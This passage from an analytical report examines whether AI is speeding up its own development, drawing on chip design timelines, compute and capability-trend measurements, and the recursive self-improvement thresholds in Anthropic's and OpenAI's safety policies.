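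Making many more chips eventually requires new factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it, and their factories also take years to build.

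The last step is to install the chips in a data centre with enough electricity. Getting a large grid connection often takes longer than constructing the building. In 2024 xAI avoided the wait at its Colossus 1 site in Memphis by moving into an empty factory and running gas turbines beside it, and it installed its first 100,000 chips within about four months.

| Step | Rough duration |
|---|---|
| Design, up to tape-out | 18 months to 3 years |
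| First chips and testing | 6 to 12 months |
| Growth to full production | 6 to 12 months |
| New chip or memory factory | 3 to 5 years |
| Data centre building | 1 to 2 years, sometimes much less |
| Large grid connection | 1 to 5 years or more |

Two to four years normally pass between the start of a chip's design and the start of volume production, even though the steps overlap and the chip is usually made in an existing factory. Installing the chips also takes time. OpenAI (2025) planned to deploy 10 gigawatts of chips of its own design, beginning in the second half of 2026 and finishing by the end of 2029.

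### What has changed since 2023

Nvidia now promises new products every year, but its full generations are further apart. Epoch AI dates the A100 to June 2020 and the first H100 shipments to October 2022 at the latest. Blackwell sales began in the last quarter of 2024, and Nvidia started shipping its successor, Vera Rubin, in August 2026. The gaps between generations are 28, about 25 and about 21 months. The schedule is yearly only if you count upgrades such as the GB300, a second Blackwell chip with about a third more performance per dollar than the first.

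A loop in hardware would shorten these gaps, but AI agents can't have caused much of the change so far. If Rubin took two to three years to design and most of another year to test, Nvidia began work on it in 2023 or earlier, when AI could write only short pieces of code. Nvidia also announced its yearly schedule before coding agents were much use, and it had far more money to spend on engineers than in the past. The long delay between design and sale also makes it hard to rule out a loop, because today's agents could be speeding up chip design a great deal without yet affecting the chips customers can buy.

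In 2023, the main bottleneck in making AI chips was advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. In *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, Futurum Group still considers packaging the main bottleneck in 2026 and thinks it could delay new chips more than design does. Memory has become a second bottleneck. By 2026, the three big memory manufacturers could not make enough for all their customers, and demand from AI companies had also raised the price of memory for ordinary computers.

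Electricity is a growing problem too. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the AI chips sold so far had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting the rest of the servers and data centres. Better chips help by doing more work per watt. Epoch AI calculates that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled only every ten months, according to its *AI data centers*. Together, these rates imply that computing per watt at the record sites has grown by roughly 40% a year.

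### What AI has done in chip design

In 2021 Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie reported in *Nature* that a reinforcement learning system, later named AlphaChip, could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, a task that had taken engineers weeks or months. In 2023 Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the system as far as public information allowed and found that older methods and commercial software usually did as well or better. Google replied that the group had not first trained the system on other chips and had given it too little compute.

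*Nature* reviewed the complaints and did not retract the paper. Google says it has used AlphaChip for several generations of its TPUs, the AI chips it designs for itself. That suggests Google finds it useful, but outsiders can't check whether another method would have done better because the TPU designs are secret. Placing the blocks is also only one part of the design work, so doing it instantly would save at most the weeks or months it used to take.

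AlphaEvolve, a more general system, works much like DeepMind's earlier FunSearch, but it uses Google's Gemini models and can improve much larger programs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system made one important kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so that kernel took up only about 5% of the training time. Another kernel, for a step called attention, became up to 32.5% faster. AlphaEvolve reduced the time needed to optimise a kernel from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

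AlphaEvolve also rewrote part of a chip circuit for multiplying matrices, removing unnecessary bits. Google checked that the new version still gave correct answers and put it into the design of an upcoming TPU. This is a clear but small case of AI improving the hardware for later AI, and DeepMind gave no figure for how much the chip improved.

By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to help design its next TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days, the system found better rules for what to keep in a cache, a small, fast store of data, when similar work had previously taken people months. AI is also beginning to help with manufacturing research. Substrate, a chip manufacturing company, used AlphaEvolve to make its lithography simulations several times faster. But Google chose which successes to publish, and it hasn't compared how long a whole TPU takes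 to design with and without these tools.

OpenAI (2026) makes the boldest claim about a whole chip. In June it presented Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, developed with the chip company Broadcom. OpenAI says the two companies went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes may be a record for an advanced chip. It credits its own models with speeding up some of the design and optimisation, and also credits Broadcom's expertise and close cooperation between hardware and software engineers.

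OpenAI does not say how complete the "initial design" was. If the nine months began after engineers had fixed the chip's logic, the figure would exclude much of the usual schedule, and that pace would be fairly ordinary. Futurum Group, which used AI to produce part of its article, accepts the claim but doubts that many companies could repeat it. Broadcom had spent a decade developing the packaging, and OpenAI knew exactly what software the chip would run.

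Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, says his team starts hundreds of agents overnight to check the logic, fix the timing of signals and reduce the chip's area. The agents read the logs, look for the causes of failures, adjust the settings and try again. These tasks have clear scores, like the kernel-writing test that OpenAI uses to rate its models for self-improvement. People still decide what the chip is for and how its main parts should fit together.

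Even if AI is mostly responsible for the shorter design time, the whole cycle speeds up by less than design does. If design normally takes 24 months, and making, testing and installing the first chips takes 12 more, cutting design to nine months would reduce the total from 36 months to 21. Design would be 2.7 times as fast, but the whole cycle would be only 1.7 times as fast.

HotHardware reports that OpenAI's next chip is due in 2028, with yearly versions after that. This schedule doesn't suggest a new chip every nine months, though OpenAI may have chosen it for reasons unrelated to how fast it can design chips. Jalapeño's effect on running costs could matter more. Broadcom's chief executive says early samples cut the cost of running models by about half compared with a typical AI chip. If independent tests confirm this, a laboratory could run about twice as many AI researchers for the same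 money.

Synopsys and Cadence, which sell the software that most chip designers use, have added AI to their tools. Mirhoseini and Goldie have founded a start-up, Ricursive Intelligence, to automate chip design. But these companies have published little evidence that AI helped a complete chip reach customers sooner.

### Why faster kernels pay off first

A kernel is software, so a company can install a faster one on every suitable chip it owns as soon as the kernel passes its tests, and can restore the old one the same day if the new one has a fault. A better circuit has to be included in the next tape-out and then manufactured. It improves only the chips made afterwards, and fixing a fault in it may require making new chips.

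AI also gets feedback much faster on kernels than on chip designs. An agent can write a kernel, time it on a real chip and try again within minutes. In chip design, it relies mostly on simulations, because the first real chip arrives months after the design is finished. Small gains in software can add up across a large company. AlphaEvolve's improved rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide, and Google had used it for more than a year by May 2025.

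Gains of this size are valuable but small compared with the growth in the supply of chips. If computing capacity grows 2.5 times a year, it grows by 1% about every four days. A company would need about 70 successive gains of 1% to double what it gets from its existing chips, and the hardware limits how fast each kernel can run. New chips take longer to arrive but can bring much larger gains.

Once a better chip goes on sale, it spreads quickly as long as sales keep growing. If the total stock of computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, chips less than a year old provide about 60% of it (1 − 1/2.5). If companies stopped increasing their spending, a better chip would take much longer to make up most of the stock.

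### More chips or better chips?

Epoch AI estimates that AI computing capacity grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year between 2022 and 2025 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. Its newer estimate is lower. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but since 2024 it has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect the wait for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

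Much of this growth came from buying more chips, which isn't a technical improvement. Epoch AI's figures make it possible to separate the two. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from about $3.8 billion to about $60 billion, after inflation, while the performance that each dollar bought rose 2.5-fold:

16 (spending) × 2.5 (performance per dollar) = 40 (new computing power)

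On a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling equally, better value per dollar accounts for about a quarter of this growth and higher spending for the rest. The share from better value is about a third when calculated from Epoch AI's fitted yearly rates, which cover slightly different periods.

More recent figures for Google's TPUs show the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the total computing power of those shipments doubled, so the average chip was about 20% more powerful. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) likewise attributes the growth of the leading AI supercomputers, which doubled in performance every nine months, to both more chips and better ones.

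Performance per dollar also depends partly on how chips are priced. Epoch AI counts Nvidia's chips at their sale price, which includes a large profit, but counts Google's and Amazon's at roughly what the companies pay to have them made. If a larger share of spending goes to Google's and Amazon's chips, the average improves even if no chip does. The measure also uses each chip's theoretical maximum speed, which leaves out memory speed. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year by an index that includes memory and communication between chips, while computing capacity alone grew 2.6 times. An AI research workforce would benefit most from the capacity to run agents, so the usual figures may understate how much new chips help AI research.

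There is no clear sign that chips are improving faster than before. Since 2023, performance per dollar has grown about 49% a year. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the company's 2016 P100. That is also growth of about 49% a year. Comparing two chips is a rough way to measure a trend, but a strong feedback loop between AI and chips should have made the recent rate noticeably higher.

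Growth rates measured over shorter periods can mislead because the gains come in spurts. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then about doubled in a year as customers moved to Blackwell. Someone who looked only at 2025 might have concluded that chip progress had suddenly sped up.

### Can AI pay for its own chips?

More spending could still be part of a loop if revenue from better models paid for more chips. OpenAI calls this loop a "flywheel". It works only if customers pay enough for better AI to cover the cost of the chips it requires.

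Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling each year and OpenAI's is tripling, according to Epoch AI, and both companies have much more revenue than in 2023. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply, so companies could probably sell the output of more chips.

But AI does not yet pay for the whole expansion. Epoch AI calculated that large cloud companies' capital spending was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They must cover any shortfall from savings, loans or investors, who are betting on future revenue. The companies' operations also include advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud services, so some of the money for AI chips comes from businesses that had little to do with recent advances in AI.

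Some of the past growth can't continue for long. The large cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a much smaller increase than the 16-fold rise in spending on AI chips. The two figures cover different buyers and periods, but the gap suggests that companies moved money to AI chips from other equipment. They can do this only until AI chips and the data centres around them take up nearly the whole budget. AI laboratories can also grow, up to a point, by taking a larger share of the world's chips, since Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI.

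After that, faster growth would require higher total spending. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI is already nearly $1 trillion a year, and says that speeding up the production of compute would require "dramatic economic changes". If spending doubled every year, it would reach nearly $8 trillion in three years, about a quarter of the American economy's current annual output. Cunningham and colleagues warn that limited power or capital, or slow growth in the wider economy, could hold back compute.

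Shortages also weaken the loop. If a company doubles its budget but a lack of memory and packaging raises the price of each chip by 50%, it gets only a third more chips. The rest of the extra money goes to suppliers, who may use it to build factories, but those take years to open.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, examines when such a loop would make the whole economy grow faster and faster. In their model, this happens if each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output. They calculate that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough. Automating a task in hardware research would count about ten times as much towards that threshold as automating one in the production of final goods. Progress in chips has required more and more researchers, but extra research has still produced far larger gains there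 than in other sectors.

The 13% is low because the model assumes that the work left to people never holds back the rest. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that if it does, adding more AI workers achieves less and less, but they think AI could overcome this by taking over new tasks quickly enough. Even then, growth only just above the threshold could take many decades to become extreme. In one of their rough calculations without such bottlenecks, growth becomes extreme within six years, but this assumes that AI has fully automated software research and a small part of everything else.

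Their results suggest that AI that made chip researchers much more productive might speed up progress for longer than AI that only improved software. But the benefits would arrive one chip generation at a time, and even more slowly if they required new factories.

### Signs of a hardware loop

The idea of such a loop is older than modern AI. Ord notes that Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and later Hans Moravec, modelled AI workers speeding up Moore's law, the long trend towards more computing power for the same money. In their equations, progress could become infinitely fast within a finite time. Delays in each round would prevent this in any loop, and they are especially long for chips, which must be made in factories and physically tested.

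A more modest loop would still shorten the time from the start of a design to volume production. A good sign of such a loop would be successive chips from one company taking 36, 30 and 25 months, with each improving on the last by at least as much as earlier generations did. Tape-out dates alone would not be enough, because a company could finish designs sooner and then lose that time waiting for packaging or fixing faults that hurried engineers had missed.

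Faster growth in chip performance per dollar would be another sign. It would have to stay well above 49% a year for at least two chip generations, because a single new product can cause a temporary jump. Nvidia could also raise performance per dollar by accepting lower profits, so it would help to compare chips' manufacturing costs and performance per watt.

We would then need to link either sign to AI. A chip company could give similar parts of a design to several teams, let only some of them use AI agents, and compare the engineers' hours, the quality of the circuits and the faults in the first chips. That would be expensive for a whole chip but feasible for smaller blocks.

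Futurum Group suggests watching whether OpenAI's second chip takes less time than its first. A faster second chip would be weak evidence on its own that AI sped up the work, since it can reuse much of the first design and the engineers have more experience. Google could provide a better test by publishing when each generation of its TPUs began development, reached tape-out and entered volume production, and how many engineers worked on it. Google has designed TPUs for more than ten years, so its records go back to before AI could do much of the work.

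## Has AI progress as a whole sped up, and is AI the cause?

AI progress sped up in 2024 by both of the usual measures, but that was too early for AI agents to have caused it. Progress in Anthropic's models seems to have sped up again since about October 2025, and this time AI probably contributed. It's much less clear whether progress in the rest of the field has sped up a second time.

### The speed-up of 2024

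When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its 50% time horizon on METR's tests was about 3.5 minutes. Three years later, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. That is about eight doublings in 36 months, or one every four and a half months.

Published doubling times differ mainly because they cover periods with different start dates. Anthropic says the horizon now doubles roughly every four months, compared with every seven months before. METR's January 2026 update gave a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. The gap is this large because the horizon hardly grew during 2023. Claude Opus 3 still had a horizon of only about four minutes in March 2024, and between then and Mythos Preview the horizon doubled about every three months.

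Growth in the horizon did not clearly speed up further after 2024. Anthropic reports that the horizon grew from four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later, and to 12 hours a year after that. On those figures, it doubled about every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second. METR's January table lists only about an hour for Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model behind the middle figure, which would make the doubling times in the two years nearly equal.

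METR's series stops being informative in the spring of 2026, when a second speed-up should have been easiest to see, because the test suite has too few tasks that the strongest models fail. METR fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the January update raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But if a model completes most of these, there are few failures from which to estimate the 50% point, and METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable.

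The Epoch Capabilities Index shows a similar change in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, which Naam uses, a five-point rise corresponds to a doubling of METR's horizon. The horizon would then double every four months at the newer rate and about every seven and a half months at the earlier one. Anthropic's figures are four and seven months. The two sets of figures are consistent, but they don't independently confirm each other, because the rule comes from comparing the index with METR's horizon.

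In April 2024 AI could do little to speed up its own development, since Claude Code was not released until ten months later. A better explanation is that developers found a new way to use compute. OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in the second half of 2024. Such models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, which greatly improved their results in mathematics and coding. The release of o1 came some months after Epoch AI's estimated turning point, but an estimate from a limited number of models can easily be off by that much.

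Rising revenue is another likely cause, because it pays for more compute, which speeds up progress. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first months of 2026, it was growing eightfold a year.

Todd also points out that total revenue growth could speed up without either of the two largest companies growing faster. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. Suppose one company starts with ten times the revenue of another and grows 3.5-fold a year, while the smaller one grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. Similarly, the best score on a capability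 index can start to rise faster when a company that improves quickly overtakes one that improves slowly, even if neither has changed its pace.

### A second speed-up at Anthropic

The evidence for a second speed-up comes mostly from Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method, which comes from educational testing and estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together. This makes it possible to compare models that took different tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap. The AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

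Using this index, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR wrote that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. METR's 1.9 and Epoch AI's 90% describe different speed-ups. Epoch AI compares the whole field before and after April 2024, while METR's overall judgement compares Anthropic's current pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, after the first speed-up.

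Public models alone could not have shown outsiders this clearly. Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at those models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace. METR also had scores for three unreleased models, whose training runs finished between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. Those scores raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published in an earlier system card, to 1.9, and they fit a faster trend better than a single jump.

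The size of the speed-up depends heavily on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. At 1.1, Anthropic would hardly have sped up at all. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty within one method.

METR also warned that it could be overstating the change, according to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). For example, Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent trend look steeper. The speed-up may also apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. AI companies train their models on many such tasks, so scores on them could rise quickly while performance on messier work improved at the old rate.

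OpenAI's records of its own research tasks give some reason to take this possibility seriously. Naam derived a 15-minute horizon from them for the first seven months of 2026, and the figure for July alone was about the same. If the horizon had been doubling every four months, a seven-month average of 15 minutes would imply about 25 minutes in July. But researchers may give better agents harder tasks of the same length, which would hide an improvement. The records also cover only OpenAI, so they can't show what happened at Anthropic.

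### Has the rest of the field sped up too?

Epoch AI's public index shows no second speed-up of this size. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, slightly below its earlier figure. If the whole field had doubled its pace in October 2025, from 15 points a year to 30, the average over those two years would have been about 22. The public record is therefore hard to reconcile with a doubling across the industry, though it doesn't include unreleased models, which may now be further ahead of public ones than they used to be.

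Lorica reports that METR's estimate also fell, from 1.9 to 1.4, when it included models from other companies. One possible reason is that Anthropic was catching up. Suppose the leading company and Anthropic have both been gaining 15 points a year for years, with Anthropic ten points behind. If Anthropic closes the gap in a year while the leader keeps its pace, it gains 25 points, 1.7 times its earlier pace, although the best score in the field rises no faster.

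Mowshowitz raises this objection in his commentary on the GPT-6.2 card. He thinks there is some chance that the bend in Anthropic's trend reflects the company catching up in capabilities and resources, along with a shift in focus. Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on Epoch AI's index, but in the latest scores Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are nearly equal. Mowshowitz otherwise accepts METR's conclusion and thinks AI progress is dangerously fast.

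Catching up can't easily explain the whole bend. 80,000 Hours notes that the three internal models were better than any the public had seen, so Anthropic had apparently passed its rivals' released models. It could still have been catching up only if its rivals had even better unreleased models. That's possible, since OpenAI also uses its models internally before it sells them. Comparing the two companies' unreleased models would settle the question, but METR has investigated only Anthropic in this way.

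OpenAI's figures also don't settle whether AI progress has sped up. The GPT-6.2 card includes results from the OECI, OpenAI's own version of Epoch AI's index. Mowshowitz says there are too few data points to tell whether the new models are on the earlier trend or above it. A change in the growth rate is much harder to detect than growth itself, because analysts need several models from before and after the change.

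The evidence is weaker than Amodei's public statements suggest. In a September 2026 essay calling for AI companies to slow down, he wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". This is clearly true if it means only that AI assists development, since every leading company now uses AI to build AI. But the measurements show a faster pace at only one company. Pachocki was more cautious that month in a paper he co-wrote with Chan and others, which places AI's contribution close to, but still below, the level needed for an intelligence explosion.

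### How much of it is due to AI?

METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute didn't start growing faster, so it rules out faster compute growth as the cause of the second speed-up. Training compute could still explain much of the progress itself, because it kept growing at the earlier rate. The finding also doesn't address Tadepalli's objection, which was about compute for experiments. That could have grown faster without making any training run larger.

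Other explanations include a burst of hiring, a large new source of data and a research breakthrough. According to 80,000 Hours, these may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it lasted. This argument is convincing for a single breakthrough, which would raise scores once and leave later progress at its old pace. It's less convincing for hiring or data if Anthropic kept hiring or adding data throughout the year. METR saw records of staff numbers and data efficiency and presumably checked this, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning.

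The timing also makes it unlikely that AI was the main cause from the start. The speed-up began in October 2025, but in February 2026 Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's research work. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. For AI to cause about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, those other causes must have contributed less as AI contributed more. This could have happened if the early gains came from one-off discoveries, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

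Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) correctly describes the 80% figure as AI's share of the acceleration. AI's share of all progress is much smaller. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1, and the pace without it would be 1.2. AI would then be responsible for 40% of current progress (0.8 ÷ 2) and would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2).

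Even doubling the overall pace of progress would require researchers to be working several times as fast as they could without AI. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside larger training runs. If they produced half of the earlier progress, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total, and if they produced two thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and hasn't seen the unredacted report.

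Researchers' work is in turn only one input to finding better algorithms, because ideas need compute for testing. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, in which case labour has to speed up by the square of the required gain. Writing s for the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms, her assumptions give:

overall speed-up = (1 − s) + s × √(labour speed-up)

| If AI makes researchers this much faster | Overall speed-up if s is one half | Overall speed-up if s is two thirds |
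|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 10 times | 2.1 times | 2.4 times |

By this formula, researchers would have to work four to six times as fast for AI to produce the 1.7-fold gain implied by METR's figures. The true requirement is probably higher, because faster research also uses up easy ideas faster, so researchers need more and more help just to maintain the new pace. After allowing for this, Cotra thinks AI would now have to speed up labour roughly tenfold to cause a doubling, though she calls this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff report a similar gain, of 12-fold.

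Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but it isn't strong evidence, because METR considered those staff reports very weak and her own estimate could easily be half or double. The calculation is more useful for showing how much AI would have to speed up researchers to explain the faster progress. If AI makes researchers only twice as fast, the top of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, it can explain a speed-up of at most 1.3 times. The rest would have to come from something else, such as more compute for experiments, or from errors in measuring the pace.

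### Anthropic's twofold test

The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold covers the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR (2026) had criticised the company's February risk report for overlooking this possibility.

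Cotra describes two conditions for the threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs. By the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

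Throughout the summer and autumn, Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold. In July, its system card for Claude Opus 5 reported that the model had not crossed the threshold and wasn't close to replacing the company's researchers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September for the next Fable and Mythos models, described their effect on internal research as "in line with current trends". Later that month, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 again concluded that AI had not caused a doubling, though Mowshowitz says it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

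Anthropic's position became harder to defend in November. In its US filing to sell shares to the public, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its estimate of a doubling the same week, and Cotra concluded from it that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Four days after METR's report, Anthropic released the models described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and still didn't count the threshold as met. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly objects to that decision, citing METR's estimate of 1.9.

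Both sides can find support in the numbers, because the estimate of 1.9 is just below two and its confidence interval extends well below and well above two. The ratio also depends on the baseline. METR compared the current pace with an average over 19 months, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which could be higher than that average and so make the ratio smaller. If only the part of the speed-up caused by AI counts, METR's figures give about 1.7.

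But the policy requires only that the doubling be plausibly due to AI, and METR thinks most of it is. The policy also covers a doubling that Anthropic expects but hasn't yet seen. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about them several times as more data arrived. Unless Anthropic had its own reasons to expect a slowdown, it's difficult to see why it wouldn't expect a doubling.

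Anthropic may have good reasons that it hasn't published. ETV Bharat quotes McCandlish as promising a report within weeks, with the company's own analysis of its pace and its position under the policy. If that report includes each model's AECI score and the date its training finished, others could check where the bend begins and whether it still appears with a different baseline. Attributing the bend to AI would still require much of the evidence that Anthropic has kept secret.

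## What would show a real loop rather than faster ordinary development?

CSET notes that some observers see researchers' use of AI as an early stage of the process Good described, while others see people using new tools in work they still direct. Fast progress is compatible with both views, so to decide between them, researchers need to separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips and staff, then check whether each new model contributes more than the last.

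### Better software or more chips?

Suppose a company's training compute grows fivefold a year and its algorithmic efficiency threefold, which is close to estimates for the whole industry. Its effective compute, the product of the two, then grows 15-fold a year. Some time later, it is growing 25-fold a year. Either of these changes could explain the increase:

5 (compute) × 5 (efficiency) = 25

8.3 (compute) × 3 (efficiency) ≈ 25

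If the answer is 5 × 5, software progress has sped up and AI may be the cause. If it is 8.3 × 3, more chips explain the change, and software is improving no faster than before. The overall change is also smaller than it looks, because growth compounds and the company now needs about ten months to make what used to be a year's progress.

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually estimate it as the improvement that growth in training compute doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists estimate technological progress, from the growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Errors in estimates of compute therefore cause errors in estimates of software progress. If outsiders thought that compute had grown fivefold when it had grown 8.3-fold, they would wrongly conclude that software progress had sped up. Such mistakes are likely,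 because estimates of training compute are uncertain for models released since 2024.

Even perfect compute figures might not be enough to isolate software progress, because past algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a company has better algorithms than its compute lets it exploit. Increasing compute fivefold then raises effective compute 25-fold, because the company also gets five times as much out of the algorithms it already has. The usual method credits software with that second factor of five, although nobody has discovered anything. Estimating efficiency at several model sizes would show how closely real algorithms resemble this case.

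Now suppose the true answer is 5 × 5 and the efficiency gain comes from real discoveries. The company may also have hired more researchers or given them more compute for experiments. If people with those resources but no AI would have raised efficiency 4.2-fold a year, AI accounts for only about a third of the software speed-up, measured on a logarithmic scale.

The strength of the loop depends on how much more each new model helps than the one before it, so measuring it requires a comparison with an older model. A comparison with no AI measures only how much AI helps in total. If researchers would have raised efficiency 4.9-fold using last year's model, the newest one adds very little, and the loop would be weak even if AI was very useful.

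Faster progress alone would not show that AI was the cause, so forecasts of the overall pace don't settle whether there is a real loop. In a METR study from August 2025, for example, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%.

### What to look for in data, training and hardware

The table applies this reasoning to the three cycles. Analysts would have to adjust for growth in compute and staff before using it.

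| Cycle | Ordinary development | Self-sustaining loop | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Data improve as companies spend more on experts and compute, and the gains from AI-made data shrink from one model to the next | On the same budget, each model makes data that save its successor more compute than the last model's data did | A company learns from a stronger rival's model, or a lax scorer accepts wrong answers |
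| Training | Each equal gain in efficiency takes at least as long as the one before | Each equal gain takes less time than the one before, over several full cycles | Frequent releases from one base model, a single breakthrough, or unreported growth in compute |
| Hardware | Companies buy more chips, while performance per dollar keeps growing by about 49% a year | Successive chips reach volume production sooner and improve by at least as much, and performance per dollar grows faster for several generations | An early tape-out followed by delays, lower profit margins, or the launch of one very good chip |

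The answers could differ between cycles, and hardware will take the longest to judge. A chip that engineers began designing with AI agents in 2026 would normally reach volume production between 2028 and 2030, and showing a trend would take several such chips.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, includes a test for recursive self-improvement. The April 2025 edition reserves the Critical level for a model "capable of recursively self improving", which it equates with fully automated AI research. A model qualifies if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". It also qualifies if it causes a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and can sustain this pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which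 implies about 20 weeks in 2024. Once a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that are good enough.

This wording may change, because OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the announcement of the 2025 edition. *Path to Astra* rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, but not for self-improvement. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a replacement framework since, so the 2025 text is the best available guide.

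More chips alone would be very unlikely to meet the speed condition. If effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, three months at five times that pace would raise it about 30-fold. Training compute growing fivefold a year would increase only 1.5-fold in that time, so software would have to supply the remaining factor of about 20. A company could still meet the condition through a sudden large increase in compute. The framework also includes no method for establishing that a model caused the improvement.

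Avoiding false alarms this way makes the warning late, because a company that has kept up five times the old pace for three months has already made 15 months' worth of progress. The condition also doesn't test for feedback. Progress could jump to five times the old pace and stay there, which would meet the condition without being a self-sustaining acceleration. A loop could sustain itself for a long time before progress became that fast. Anthropic's twofold threshold would give an earlier warning.

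*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to compare progress between releases or specify how long "several months" is. It proposes that OpenAI instead halt when a model's 50% time horizon on METR's tests passes two months, as judged by an independent body. OpenAI's leadership currently makes the final decision on the advice of an internal safety group.

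A fixed time horizon, such as two months of full-time work, would be clearer. But that is more than 300 hours, and METR considers its current measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so someone would first have to build many much longer tasks. A long horizon would also show only that a model could do long tasks, not that it had made the next model arrive sooner.

### Experiments inside a company

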